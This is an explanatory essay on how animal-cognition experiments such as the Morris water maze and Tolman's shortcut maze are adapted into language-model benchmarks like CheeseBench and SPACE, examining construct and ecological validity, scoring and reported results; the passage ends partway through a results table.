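# Animal-cognition experiments as tests for AI systems: how the protocols are translated and what the translation loses

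## Background: how animal experiments work and what makes a test valid

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. Its subjects range from apes and crows to octopuses and bees, and it shares many methods with research on human infants, who cannot follow spoken instructions either. Since the late 2010s AI researchers have given versions of these experiments to artificial systems. Some built simulated worlds in which a software agent moves about and looks for food, as in the Animal-AI Testbed. Others turned mazes and route-learning tasks into pictures and text for language models, as in SPACE, a 2024 benchmark from Apple. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed method of scoring.)

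A rat in a maze walks, smells things and gets hungry, whereas a language model receives a block of input and returns text. Translating an animal experiment for a language model therefore always changes the experiment, and what the model's score means depends on whether the change affected a part that mattered to the test's validity.

### The parts of an animal experiment

An experiment's protocol specifies the apparatus, the training, what the subject senses and can do, the reward, the controls and the scoring. Even a simple maze study has to settle many of these details. In *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats*, each rat first spent three days in the maze with the same pattern in both arms. On the first two days, it explored freely for five minutes. This step, called habituation, keeps fear and novelty from overwhelming the measurement. On the third day,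 the rat made seven unrewarded choices to show which side it already preferred. In testing, the experimenters changed the pattern on the other side.

In a test trial, the rat spent 15 seconds in the start box and then chose an arm. The choice counted once all four of its legs were inside. The rat stayed there for 15 seconds or until it had eaten. Most of the patterns had equal amounts of black and white, so that a liking for dark or bright places would be less likely to be mistaken for a preference between patterns.

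A rat has to learn what the task is by trial and error, because nobody can explain it. On the jumping stand designed by the psychologist Karl Lashley, a rat faces two doors, one with vertical stripes and one with horizontal stripes. If it jumps at the correct door, the door falls open and the rat finds food behind it. If it jumps at the wrong door, the door stays shut and the rat drops into a net about two feet below. The experimenter swaps the doors from side to side at random, so a rat that always jumps left scores 50%, the same as if it chose at random (the chance level). Much of what the rat learns in the early trials is that the stripes matter and the side does not, which an experimenter could tell a person in one sentence. A slow learning curve on this apparatus can therefore mean that the rat has trouble telling the stripes apart, or only that it took a long time to work out the task.

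Training alone rarely shows what an animal has learned, and experimenters usually learn more from a trial in which they change something. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran rats through a Y-shaped maze with water in the right arm and food in the left, while the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. Then they made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial afterwards, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty ones did the opposite. The rats had not needed food or water in the maze before, so they must have learned the locations during the earlier runs.

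Control conditions help rule out other explanations for an animal's behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may be continuing a habit of dropping nuts from a height that is older than cars. An experimenter can compare how often they drop nuts with and without a car approaching, but must keep the time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree the same. The most common alternative explanation is associative learning, the gradual strengthening of links between stimuli, actions and rewards.

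Finding the right control can take years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a case from infant research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer helpers. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helping episodes but not in the hindering ones. When they moved the bounce to the hindering episodes, the infants preferred the hinderer. When the circle bounced in both, their choices split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that the critics had made the circle's goal harder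 to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### Why AI researchers borrowed the methods

Animal tests are useful for AI partly because they don't rely on language. A language model has learned from so much human writing that a question in plain English may resemble thousands of questions and answers it has already processed. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of rodent tasks rewritten for language models, withholds task-specific instructions and returns only a number as reward, which puts the model closer to the position of the rat on the jumping stand. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2020 that animal research offers AI "a compendium of well understood, nonlinguistic, intelligent behaviour". These tests only partly avoid the problem of familiarity, because the classic experiments have been published and a model may recognise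 one.

Animal researchers also have a century of practice studying subjects whose senses and habits differ from their own. The main argument of *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) is that tests built around humans can lead a researcher to credit a system with an ability it lacks or to miss one it has, and that animal psychologists have already made both mistakes and developed tools to guard against them.

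Mitchell lists several reasons why a high score on an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark may overstate what a system can do. The system may have seen the test items in its training data, assembled an answer from similar questions, or exploited some accidental regularity in the items. Evaluators also tend to report accuracy alone, without checking whether the system gives the same answer when asked again or copes with small variations that would not bother a person.

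A test that is valid for animals is not automatically suitable for a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones. Much of their concern also applies to tests for rats, because psychologists validated those tests on rats. The better reason to borrow animal tests is that they come with habits of using controls and questioning results, so a benchmark that copies the maze but omits the controls probably loses the more valuable part.

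### Construct validity, performance and competence

Psychologists use the term "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, because nobody can observe that ability directly. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on AI model evaluation, the construct is the ability to do mathematics, the task is multiplying three-digit integers, and the metric might be the share of correct answers. Construct validity is how well a test measures its construct.

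Tryon (1942) warned against labelling a rat's score "maze ability", since the label implies a general capacity to learn all kinds of mazes. He preferred a description such as the total number of blind alleys entered in a particular ten-unit T-maze during 30 trials, under fully specified conditions. Using the broader label requires showing that rats that do well in this maze also do well in others. Similarly, a benchmark with "spatial reasoning" or "planning" in its title needs evidence that systems that do well on it also do well on other tests of that ability.

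Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability it has. Hugh Blodgett separated the two in an experiment published in 1929. One group of rats found food at the end of a six-unit maze every day. A second group found no food there for the first six days, kept entering blind alleys, and appeared to learn very little. Food appeared on the seventh day, and immediately afterwards this group's errors dropped sharply. The rats had been learning the layout all along, but their scores hadn't shown it because they had no reason to hurry.

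Animals sometimes fail a test even though they have the ability it is meant to measure. Voudouris and colleagues describe a test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence, but it later turned out that the container distracted them and they were tracking it instead of the reward. Other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the corresponding mistake with language models, which is to overlook a side demand of the task that lowers performance. An animal can also pass a test without the ability, as Clever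 Hans did, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face.

### Three meanings of ecological validity

Critics often say that a test lacks ecological validity. The term has at least three meanings, and a test can be valid in one sense but not in the others.

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, used it to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. An animal never has direct access to the things it cares about, such as food or a safe hole. It has only cues at its sense organs, each a more or less reliable sign of something further off. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reprints, he calls ecological validity "a statistical concept based on the principles of contingency or correlation". The term describes an environment and the cues in it, not whether an experiment is realistic.

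A maze makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose each trial offers a striped arm and a plain arm, with food in exactly one of them, and the striped arm has it on 75 trials in 100. An arm with stripes then holds food with probability 0.75 and an arm without stripes with probability 0.25. Because half of all arms have stripes and half of all arms hold food, the correlation is simply the difference between the two probabilities:

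0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

The correlation between stripes and food is 1 if the food is always behind the stripes, and 0 if the experimenter places the food by coin toss. It would also be close to 0 in a field or a barn, where stripes have little to do with food.

Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean resemblance, or how far a test represents the conditions in which the subject normally uses the ability. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how writers came to confuse Brunswik's correlation with his separate proposal, representative design. In representative design, an experimenter first specifies the situations that the results should apply to, then samples test situations from them, much as a pollster samples voters. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with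 extending the term to the generalisation of findings beyond the laboratory. He defends both uses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

A test's validity also depends on whether its scores predict what the subject does outside the test. Clinicians care most about this because they need to know whether a patient who fails a planning test will also fail to manage the shopping.

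Two imaginary mazes show how a test can be valid in one sense but not in another. The first has bare white corridors under bright lights, and stripes always mark the food. Brunswik's correlation is therefore 1, though the maze looks little like a rat's burrow. Its scores might still predict which rats will find their way back to food fastest in a large outdoor pen, but the only way to find out would be to test the same rats in both places. The second maze looks far more natural, with dark earth tunnels that smell of other rats, but the experimenter hides the food at random before every trial. No cue in the maze shows where the food is, so if a rat's score is how soon it reaches the food, the score is mostly luck and predicts nothing.

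Researchers do assume that a test that resembles daily life also predicts how people function in it. Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualization of the term “ecological validity” in neuropsychological research on executive function*, reviewed 90 studies of lifelike tests of planning and self-control. Only 28 defined ecological validity. Of those, 14 required both resemblance and prediction, ten required only prediction and four required only resemblance. In one study, the researchers included prediction in their definition, found no association between their test and two measures of daily functioning, and still called the test ecologically valid. Pinson (2025) found similar inconsistency across 118 engineering publications and points out that nobody has proven that more realism improves validity.

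Researchers have argued about realism since the earliest animal-cognition experiments. In 1899 Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in small boxes could not be expected to act naturally. Edward Thorndike, who had built the boxes, replied that Mills never said what was wrong with them and "simply names them unnatural". Later work has strengthened Thorndike's point. Mercado, in *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, describes bottlenose dolphins that performed an echo-recognition task almost without error, day and night, for more than two weeks. Watching dolphins in the wild would be unlikely to reveal that ability. An artificial test can therefore be a good one if the experimenter can say what they are trying to learn from it.

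Urie Bronfenbrenner's 1977 definition of ecological validity, which Holleman and colleagues also discuss, is especially useful for machines. He asked whether the environment, as the subject experiences it, has the properties the investigator assumes. For a language model, answering that question requires checking what input the model actually receives.

### What reaches a language model

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters that the model handles as single symbols. Common sequences tend to get their own token. As Voudouris and colleagues explain, "100" and "99" may each be one token, which causes trouble with a sum like 100100100 + 999999 because the tokens need not line up by digit place. A maze drawn in typed characters has a similar problem. A row of eight wall symbols might become one token or several, and the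 cell directly below another appears some distance later in the sequence. The model therefore has to work out from positions in the sequence which cells form a column, which a person can see at a glance.

A multimodal model accepts images or video as well as text. In a common design, software resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches, and a neural network turns the patches into lists of numbers that enter the model alongside the text tokens. An image 448 pixels on a side, cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, gives a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 patches. Detail much finer than a patch can get lost, particularly if the resizing has already blurred it. Video usually arrives as a sequence of still frames, perhaps one or two per second, and the model misses anything that happens between them. It also gets none of the signals from muscles and balance that a walking rat uses to sense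 how far it has turned. A task's presentation is the form in which it reaches the model, and one maze can have several: a picture, a series of frames, a grid of characters, a list of which places connect to which, or a simulated world that sends a new view after every move.

The largest difference between animals and models is in memory. A model's context is everything it can take into account at one moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any images or files. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so by default the model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Chat programs get around this by resending the earlier conversation with each new message, and products with a "memory" feature save notes and insert them into later sessions. Researchers can change the weights by training a model further on a task, but most who test a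 finished language model do not.

When a rat is given one trial a day, the first 29 trials have changed its brain by the time it starts the thirtieth. A model starts the thirtieth trial afresh unless the experimenter gives it a transcript of the first 29. Overnight, the rat may also forget some of what it learned, but the transcript stays the same.

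## Rodent learning tasks rewritten as text

Zacharie Bugaud of the Astera Institute built *CheeseBench* from nine tasks that neuroscientists give to rats and mice. Each apparatus becomes a grid of typed characters, where # is a wall, a dot or a tilde is open floor, and an arrow shows the animal and the direction it faces. The model steers the arrow with four commands (forward, rotate left, rotate right and stay) and receives a numerical reward. The translation keeps the layout and the rule of each task but replaces most of what the animal senses. The last column of the table gives Bugaud's estimate of the success rate for trained rodents.

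| Task | What the animal meets | What the model meets | Rodent estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris water maze | A pool with a hidden platform | A grid with the platform printed on it | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Light and noise, and one escape hole among decoys | A small penalty for each step | 80% |
| Star maze | Corridors leading to a hidden goal | Corridors leading to a visible marker | 80% |
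| T-maze | Two arms with their own smells and textures | Two arms without smell or touch | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Eight arms, four of them with food | Eight arms, four of them with a reward | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | An object, a delay, then a choice in which the new object wins | Symbols, with the delay counted in steps | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Levers and food pellets | Levers and a number | 90% |
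| Shuttle box | A sound, then a shock unless the animal changes compartments | A text signal, then a negative number | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Two chambers, one of which comes with food or a drug | Two chambers, one of which comes with a reward | 75% |

### One prompt for all nine tasks

Every task starts with the same prompt, which doesn't identify the task or what earns a reward. Bugaud calls this a blind protocol.

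On each turn, the model receives the current grid, its last five observations, and the moves it made in response. It replies with up to eight moves and a note of at most 500 characters, or about 80 words. The note is the model's only record of anything more than five turns old, so if the model finds an empty arm and doesn't write that down, it soon loses that information. The model can revise its note only between turns, after all its moves have run, whereas a rat can notice something at every step.

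The protocol gives the model guidance that a rat doesn't get. According to the documentation of the *CheeseBench* software, the prompt describes the model as "an embodied agent placed in a behavioral experiment" whose only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It also explains the arrow and the walls and includes general strategy advice: repeat whatever brings a positive reward, change course after a negative one, keep track of position, test hypotheses, look for patterns and plan efficiently. The advice reveals little about how to solve a maze, but repeating what brings a reward is nearly the whole solution to the operant chamber, which tests whether the animal will learn to press the lever that delivers a reward. When Bugaud tried a stripped-down prompt on one model, its average success fell from 46.7% to 35.6%, so the advice may help, although these comparisons are noisy.

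### A hidden platform that the model can see

In *Morris water maze* (2008), the neuroscientist Richard Morris describes the task he introduced in the early 1980s. A rat swims in a round pool 1.5 to 2 metres across, in water clouded with milk or latex. A platform 10 to 15 centimetres wide sits 1.5 centimetres below the surface. Nothing near the platform marks its position, so the rat has to locate it using objects around the room. Each trial starts from a different point at the edge, so repeating the same swim doesn't work. With training, the rat reaches the platform sooner and by a straighter path.

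Reaching the platform sooner doesn't prove that the rat remembers the place. Morris mentions reports that even blind rats do surprisingly well in the pool, except on probe trials, in which the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for 60 seconds. A well-trained rat heads for the correct quarter of the pool and repeatedly crosses the platform's old position. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, generally do badly on this test.

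Researchers also run control trials with a visible platform. An animal that can't reach it may have poor eyesight or little motivation to escape, so its failure with the hidden platform is weak evidence about its memory. One mouse experiment, reported in *Amyloid Plaques Ameliorate Memory Deficits and Hippocampal Neuron Loss*, had all three stages: three days with a flag on the platform, five days without the flag, and a probe trial a day later.

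*CheeseBench*'s water maze shows the platform as a symbol on a grid. Bugaud ran a simple search program that finds the symbol and plots a route to it. The program scored 100% with no memory of earlier trials.

Bugaud acknowledges that this score reflects symbol reading and not spatial search, but maintains that a language model still needs spatial learning to use the symbol. The paper also lists the hidden goal among the features that the text version preserves, which is hard to accept because every new grid shows the platform's location again. The model does have to discover that the symbol is worth reaching, since the prompt doesn't say so, and it has to turn a position on a map into a series of turns and forward steps. But neither task requires it to remember a place. The text version is closest to the visible-platform trials that Morris describes as a control. Passing it doesn't show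 that a model has spatial memory, and a model may fail simply because it has trouble reading the grid.

This looks fairly easy to fix. The program could print the platform as open water until the arrow lands on it, and finish with a probe trial that records where the arrow spends its steps. The map would still make the task easier than it is for a rat, because a model could write "row 7, column 12" in its notes and never use the landmarks. *CheeseBench* has two other text views that would make this harder, one cropped around the arrow and one imitating a first-person view, but Bugaud used the full map in every experiment.

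A different water-maze procedure might suit language models better. The experimenter moves the platform every day, so on the day's first trial the rat has to search, usually for about a minute. On the second trial it gets there much faster, having learned the new position from a single visit. Rats with complete hippocampal damage never show this rapid improvement, even after long training. The procedure needs only two consecutive trials, which fit easily into a model's context. It measures the improvement from the first trial to the second, and a general skill at finding symbols would help about equally on both.

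### The radial arm maze

The radial arm maze has eight arms leading out from a central platform. In the standard version, four arms always contain food and four never do, which lets an experimenter separate two kinds of memory. Entering an arm that never has food is an error of reference memory, which holds what stays true from one trial to the next. Going back into an arm already visited on the same trial is an error of working memory. *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories* notes that damage to the hippocampus increases working memory errors in this task but not reference memory errors.

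*CheeseBench* keeps the radial arm maze's eight arms and four rewards, and requires the model to visit all four rewarded arms without re-entering any of them. Unlike the water maze, this task requires the model to keep track of which arms it has visited within a trial. Each trial is scored only as a pass or fail, so the score can't show which kind of error the model made or whether it ran out of steps.

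The best model Bugaud tested succeeded on one of 20 radial arm maze trials (5%), against an estimated 70% for rodents. A subject that picked one of the eight arms at random each time would succeed on about 3.5% of trials. Bugaud attributed the failures to the need to keep track of visited arms over 20 or more steps, which he called very difficult for models that generate text one token at a time. He also acknowledged that a different interface, such as one in which the model updates its notes after every step, might change the outcome substantially.

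### Senses, motivation and training

The text version of the radial arm maze has no scent, which is no great loss because a rat could use its own scent instead of its memory to avoid arms it had already visited. To prevent this, the *PKMζ* experimenters wiped the maze with alcohol between trials and rotated it by 90 degrees every day. In the T-maze, however, smell and touch help an animal tell where it is, and Bugaud lists both as missing.

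Motivation is a more serious loss, because rodent experimenters put so much work into controlling it. Short rations had brought the *PKMζ* rats down to 85 to 90% of their normal weight by the time training began. Even then, as *Floor vibrations for motivation and feedback* explains, food becomes a weaker reward as the animal fills up during the session. The water maze uses cold water as the motivation. Morris keeps the pool at about 25°C, roughly 13 degrees below body temperature, which is unpleasant enough to make a rat want to leave. Performance improves at 19°C and gets worse at 12°C, so water temperature can change a rat's score without any change in its memory.

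In the text version, a model gets a number instead of food or a shock, and the number has the same value on the last trial as on the first. The model doesn't get full, cold or tired. This removes several reasons why an animal might fail despite knowing the answer, but it also means the text version can't measure how hunger or fear changes behaviour. That matters most in the shuttle box, where a rat learns to run when it hears a sound because the sound has come to predict a shock. A negative number after a text signal preserves the sequence of events, but there is no reason to assume that it affects a model the way a shock affects a rat.

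According to *Translating Neurobehavioral Toxicity Across Species From Zebrafish to Rats to Humans*, mice in the water maze may float instead of searching, hug the wall, or climb onto the platform and jump straight off again. Rats rarely do these things. Bugaud took the water maze estimate from mice, so behaviour unrelated to spatial memory may be lowering it. Similarly, the models sometimes write a command that the program can't read, which *CheeseBench* counts as a wasted step. The larger models almost never did this, but those with 3 billion parameters did it about once every two trials.

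Rats take five or six days to master a properly run water maze at four trials a day. The mice in *Myokine Cathepsin B as a Key Muscle–Brain Axis Regulator* also had a ten-minute swim in the empty pool the day before training began. If a mouse hadn't found the platform after 60 seconds, the experimenters guided it there and let it stay for ten seconds, so a mouse that failed a trial was still shown where the platform was. Bugaud describes no such help for the models, which have to learn from their trials and carry forward what they learn in 500 characters.

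### Results

Bugaud's April 2026 paper tested six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, succeeding on an average of 52.6% of trials across the nine tasks. An agent that moved at random scored 32.1%, and the rodent estimates averaged 78.9%. Two of the six models did worse than the random agent.

The models did best on conditioning, where the task is to learn which action brings a reward or prevents a punishment. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 94% in the operant chamber, and the 32-billion-parameter one reached 95% in the shuttle box. Neither result requires much sophistication, since Bugaud also tested a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations, and it scored 98% and 100% on the same two tasks. It scored 0% on every spatial task.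 The 100% is a little suspicious because it covers all 40 shuttle-box trials, including the first. Unless the program had practised beforehand, it passed that trial before it could have learned what the signal meant, so passing may not require learning about the signal.

The shuttle box also shows how erratic the scores are. The 72-billion-parameter model scored only 35% on it, 60 points below the smaller model in the same family. Each score comes from a single run, so neither deserves much weight.

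Increasing model size beyond 7 billion parameters brought no clear gain. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 25.9%, while those with 32 and 72 billion averaged 48.0% and 49.3%. The differences between the two larger models and the 7-billion-parameter model are small enough to be due to chance. Bugaud tested no commercial models and notes that they may perform differently, so these scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

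### How much the settings matter

Bugaud also tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under different settings, and its average score ranged from 20% to 57%. The model scored lowest when asked for up to 16 moves per turn, which forces it to plan far ahead without seeing the results. It scored 51.9% with four moves per turn and 28.9% with one. Asking it to reason step by step before acting lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%.

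The most surprising result was that giving the model more memory lowered its score, from 57.0% with one past step in view to 46.7% with three, 31.1% with five, and 26.7% with ten. Bugaud suggests that the model couldn't pick out what mattered from many old grids, and did better when it had to rely on its own notes. That is plausible for a small model from 2025, but there is little reason to expect the same of a model that handles long inputs well.

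These comparisons used 15 trials per task and a single run for each setting. Several of them include the default settings, which happens to show how noisy the scores are. With those settings, the same model scored 31.1% in the memory comparison, 45.9% in the comparison of moves per turn and 46.7% in the comparison of prompts. It scored 52.6% in the main results, which used more trials on most tasks.

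Each average in the comparisons is based on 135 trials (15 on each of nine tasks). If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so a gap of more than 15 points between identical setups is larger than one would expect. But the trials probably aren't independent, because a model that writes a wrong theory into its notes early on may carry it through the rest of the run, making the 15 trials more like one long trial. The 30-point difference between one past step and ten is still large enough to take seriously, but the 11-point drop with the stripped-down prompt could easily be noise.

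Bugaud correctly concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface. The same applies to rats, whose scores would also change if an experimenter changed the water temperature or the platform size. But rodent researchers have spent decades finding settings that work for rats, while the benchmark's default settings did not suit even the model Bugaud tested most.

### Where the rodent figures come from

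No rodent has taken *CheeseBench*, so Bugaud estimated rodent performance on each task from published learning curves, which plot how animals improve over days of training. The original experiments used different measures, such as path length in the water maze and errors in the Barnes maze. Bugaud converted each measure into a pass-or-fail criterion that would make sense on the grid, then used the shape of the curve to estimate what share of trials a trained animal would pass. The paper describes these estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points.

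Some of the rat scores used for comparison are debatable. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, in a study of whether exercise improves learning. Rats that hadn't exercised reached only about 53%. The 80% for delayed non-match to sample is the level rats had to reach on the easiest version of a touchscreen task, so it is closer to a pass mark than a typical score. For the radial arm maze, Bugaud chose a strict criterion and notes that the original rats scored higher on simpler measures.

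The software documentation for *CheeseBench* gives the same nine percentages as the paper but cites different source articles for five of them. The two also differ on the amount of training. Shuttle-box rats reach 70% after five sessions in the paper and after ten in the documentation, and the non-match task takes 30 sessions in one source and three in the other. These estimates can support a statement like "far below a trained rat", but they are too imprecise to rank two scores ten points apart.

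The rodent figures also come from animals at the end of training, while a model's score averages all its trials, including the first ones, when it couldn't have known what to do. A model that failed the first five of its 20 water maze trials and reached the platform on the other 15 would score 75%, ten points below the mouse estimate, even though it had stopped making mistakes.

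## Route retracing and shortcuts from video, maps and text

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman tested whether rats that had learned one route to food also knew where the food was and could take a shortcut to it. His experiment became a textbook illustration of a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and how they relate to each other that doesn't depend on the animal's current position. The experiment also inspired one of the main tasks in SPACE.

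### Tolman's shortcut experiment

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a path that went straight ahead, turned left, then right, then right again, and ended at a food box. A desk lamp behind the food box gave the only light in the room. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters removed the food box and most of the path, blocked the remaining stretch, and added 18 new paths radiating from the table. Each rat then had six minutes to run to the end of a new path.

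Of the 53 rats that chose, 19 (36%) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. The experimenters counted only the 12 full-length paths, so a rat choosing at random would have taken path 6 about 8% of the time. Only 9% of the rats took either of the two paths closest to the blocked one. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that some of the rats had learned the location of the food as well as the series of turns that led to it.

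Tolman and colleagues rejected the explanation that the rats simply ran towards the lamp. They argued that the lamp looked much the same from paths 5 and 7, yet only five rats in total chose those paths.

Another possible explanation is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its own movements and adds them up. In Tolman's apparatus, the training route went 36 inches forward from the middle of the table, then 18 left, 18 forward and 60 right. That put the food 54 inches forward and 42 to the right, about 38 degrees to the right of the original path. Path 6 pointed 40 degrees to the right, so a rat could have chosen it by keeping a running total of its movements, without a map.

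*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) identifies a problem with this explanation. Path integration accumulates small errors, so some rats should have ended up on the paths next to path 6, but Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance. In a later experiment, four blind rats did take the shortcut. That result fits path integration better, but four rats is a very small sample.

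A more serious problem is that later experiments have rarely replicated the original result. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 13 studies containing 47 experiments, including Tolman's, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Differences in the rats' breed, sex or training don't seem to explain why Tolman's results were so unusual.

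People don't reliably take the shortcut either. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality. According to Duvelle and Grieves, fewer participants took the shortcut when the experimenters moved the light, and many headed for the light instead. Yet when asked to point to the goal, the groups that had mostly missed the shortcut pointed as accurately as the group that had used it most. They apparently knew where the goal was but didn't act on it, the same gap between competence and performance that Blodgett's rats showed.

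None of this shows that animals lack cognitive maps. The water maze, where rats start from different points and can use several landmarks, is a better test for such a map. Failing to take a shortcut is weak evidence that a subject has no map, and taking a shortcut doesn't prove that it has one.

In studies of human route learning, participants learn a route through an unfamiliar place, then point to landmarks they can't see, estimate straight-line distances, draw a map, retrace the route or look for a shortcut.

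### SPACE and its three presentations

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, turned those five measures into tasks for language models. These tasks form the large-scale part of the SPACE benchmark and test the ability to find one's way around an environment. The other ten tasks are small-scale and concern shapes, layouts and memory, including mental rotation, perspective taking and maze completion. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that many animal species have shown large-scale abilities, whereas research on small-scale ones is specific to humans. Comparisons with animals therefore depend mainly on the five large-scale tasks.

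The researchers designed ten layouts, drawing on Tolman's work and later navigation studies. They built three environments from each layout, 30 in total, by changing the walls, floors and landmarks. The landmarks are paintings on the walls that show things like a guitar or a lawn mower.

A model can receive each environment in three ways. The egocentric version is a series of pictures from the position of someone walking through it. The allocentric version is a picture from above of the surrounding 2.5 by 2.5 metres, with the model always at the centre and letters marking landmarks. The text version shows the same picture as five rows of five characters, where 0 is an obstacle, 1 is open floor and an asterisk is the model. The researchers chose characters that every tested model's tokenizer would turn into separate tokens, so that several wall symbols would not merge into one.

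Both map presentations show the model only a small part of the environment at a time, through a window that moves with it, so it has to work out how the views fit together. They do remove the need to keep track of which way one is facing, because the picture keeps the same orientation when the model turns a corner.

### How a navigation run works

Route retracing starts with a walkthrough, a video of the shortest route from a starting point to a goal. The first-person walkthroughs have 61 to 240 frames, and the map walkthroughs have 13 to 72. The model first writes an analysis of the video. The program then returns the model to the start, identifies the goal and sends the current view.

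The model replies with a sentence or two of reasoning, a statement of what it intends to do, and one action. In the first-person version, it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. In the map version, it can move one cell in any of four directions or stop. After each reply, the program carries out the action and sends a new view. If the model stops anywhere except at the goal, it fails the run.

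The map prompts contain a small mistake. They include an instruction to stop at the goal, but the required answer format lists only up, down, left and right, so a model that took the format literally could never stop. The tested models evidently got around this at least some of the time, but the mistake may have lowered their scores.

The score is success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues took from a 2018 paper by Peter Anderson and others on testing navigation programs:

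SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of runs. For each run i, Sᵢ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the model took. Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres in each of three runs. The model goes straight to the goal in the first run, walks 20 metres to reach it in the second, and stops in the wrong place in the third:

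(1/3) × (10/10 + 10/20 + 0) = 0.5

SPACE reports this as 50 out of 100. The model reached the goal in two of the three runs but received only half credit for one of them because of the detour. Under SPL, a model that follows the route but stops one cell too early scores zero, the same as one that never leaves the start.

Shortcut discovery uses the same actions and score, but the walkthrough video contains detours and omits a quicker route. The prompt mentions the detours and includes an instruction to find a faster route. Tolman's rats received no such instruction and had to choose another path when they found their usual one blocked.

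Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't describe blocking the route shown in the video. If it stays open, a model can earn credit without finding any shortcut. When the route shown is twice as long as the shortest one, a model that copies it exactly scores 50, higher than any tested model's average. The shortcut score therefore measures both retracing and shortcut-finding. It would be useful to also report the percentage of runs in which the model left the route shown.

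The map versions also make path integration much easier for a model than it is for a rat. If the walkthrough goes 12 cells right, 8 up and 5 left, the goal is 7 cells right of the start and 8 above it. A model that counted correctly could head in that direction and steer around any walls. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call shortcut discovery a key indicator of cognitive mapping, but a high score on the map versions would be open to the same objection as Tolman's result.

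### Pointing and drawing become multiple choice

When people point to a hidden landmark, an experimenter can measure how many degrees off they are. SPACE instead gives four options to choose from. In one example, the model has to imagine facing the painting of a shopping cart and choose the direction of the lawn mower from −39, 111, 81 and −69 degrees. The closest options are 30 degrees apart, so a fairly good estimate that was 20 degrees off might lead to the wrong choice and get the same score as an estimate that put the lawn mower behind the viewer.

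In the distance questions, each option lists how far one landmark is from all the others. Because models were known to be bad at estimating distances in metres, the researchers made the wrong lists easier to reject by changing the ratios between the distances. In one published example, three of the four options contain the same five numbers in different orders, so knowing which landmarks are nearer is enough to choose among those three. In another example, one option includes a distance of minus 3.5 metres, so a model can rule it out without having seen the environment.

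The original task was to draw a map, but the model instead chooses among four sketches, three of which have the landmarks in the wrong places. Recognising a correct map is usually easier than drawing one, and a participant who remembers the positions of only a few landmarks may eliminate all three wrong sketches.

The researchers asked each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score 25%, the chance level.

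### The 2024 results

The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, with people's scores in brackets. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, with chance at 25%. The last two are SPL scores out of 100, and a program choosing random actions scored 0. People didn't take the navigation tasks.

| Task | First-person frames | Map pictures | Map text |
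| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction estimation | 32.0 (82.8) | 29.5 (82.9) | 28.7 (66.7) |
| Distance estimation | 36.5 (83.2) | 31.9 (82.5) | 33.3 (76.5) |
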